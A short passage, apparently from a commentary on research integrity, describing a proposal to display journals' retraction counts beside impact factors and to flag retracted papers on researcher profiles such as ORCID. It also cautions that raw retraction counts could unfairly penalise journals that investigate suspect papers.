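Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina propose to change these incentives by making retractions more visible. They propose showing journals' retraction counts and rates beside their impact factors, and clearly marking retracted papers and expressions of concern on researchers' online profiles, such as those on ORCID. A retraction count alone could penalise the wrong journals. A journal that investigates its flagged papers and retracts 50 would look worse than one that never investigated any, unless readers could also see how many suspect papers each had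 examined.
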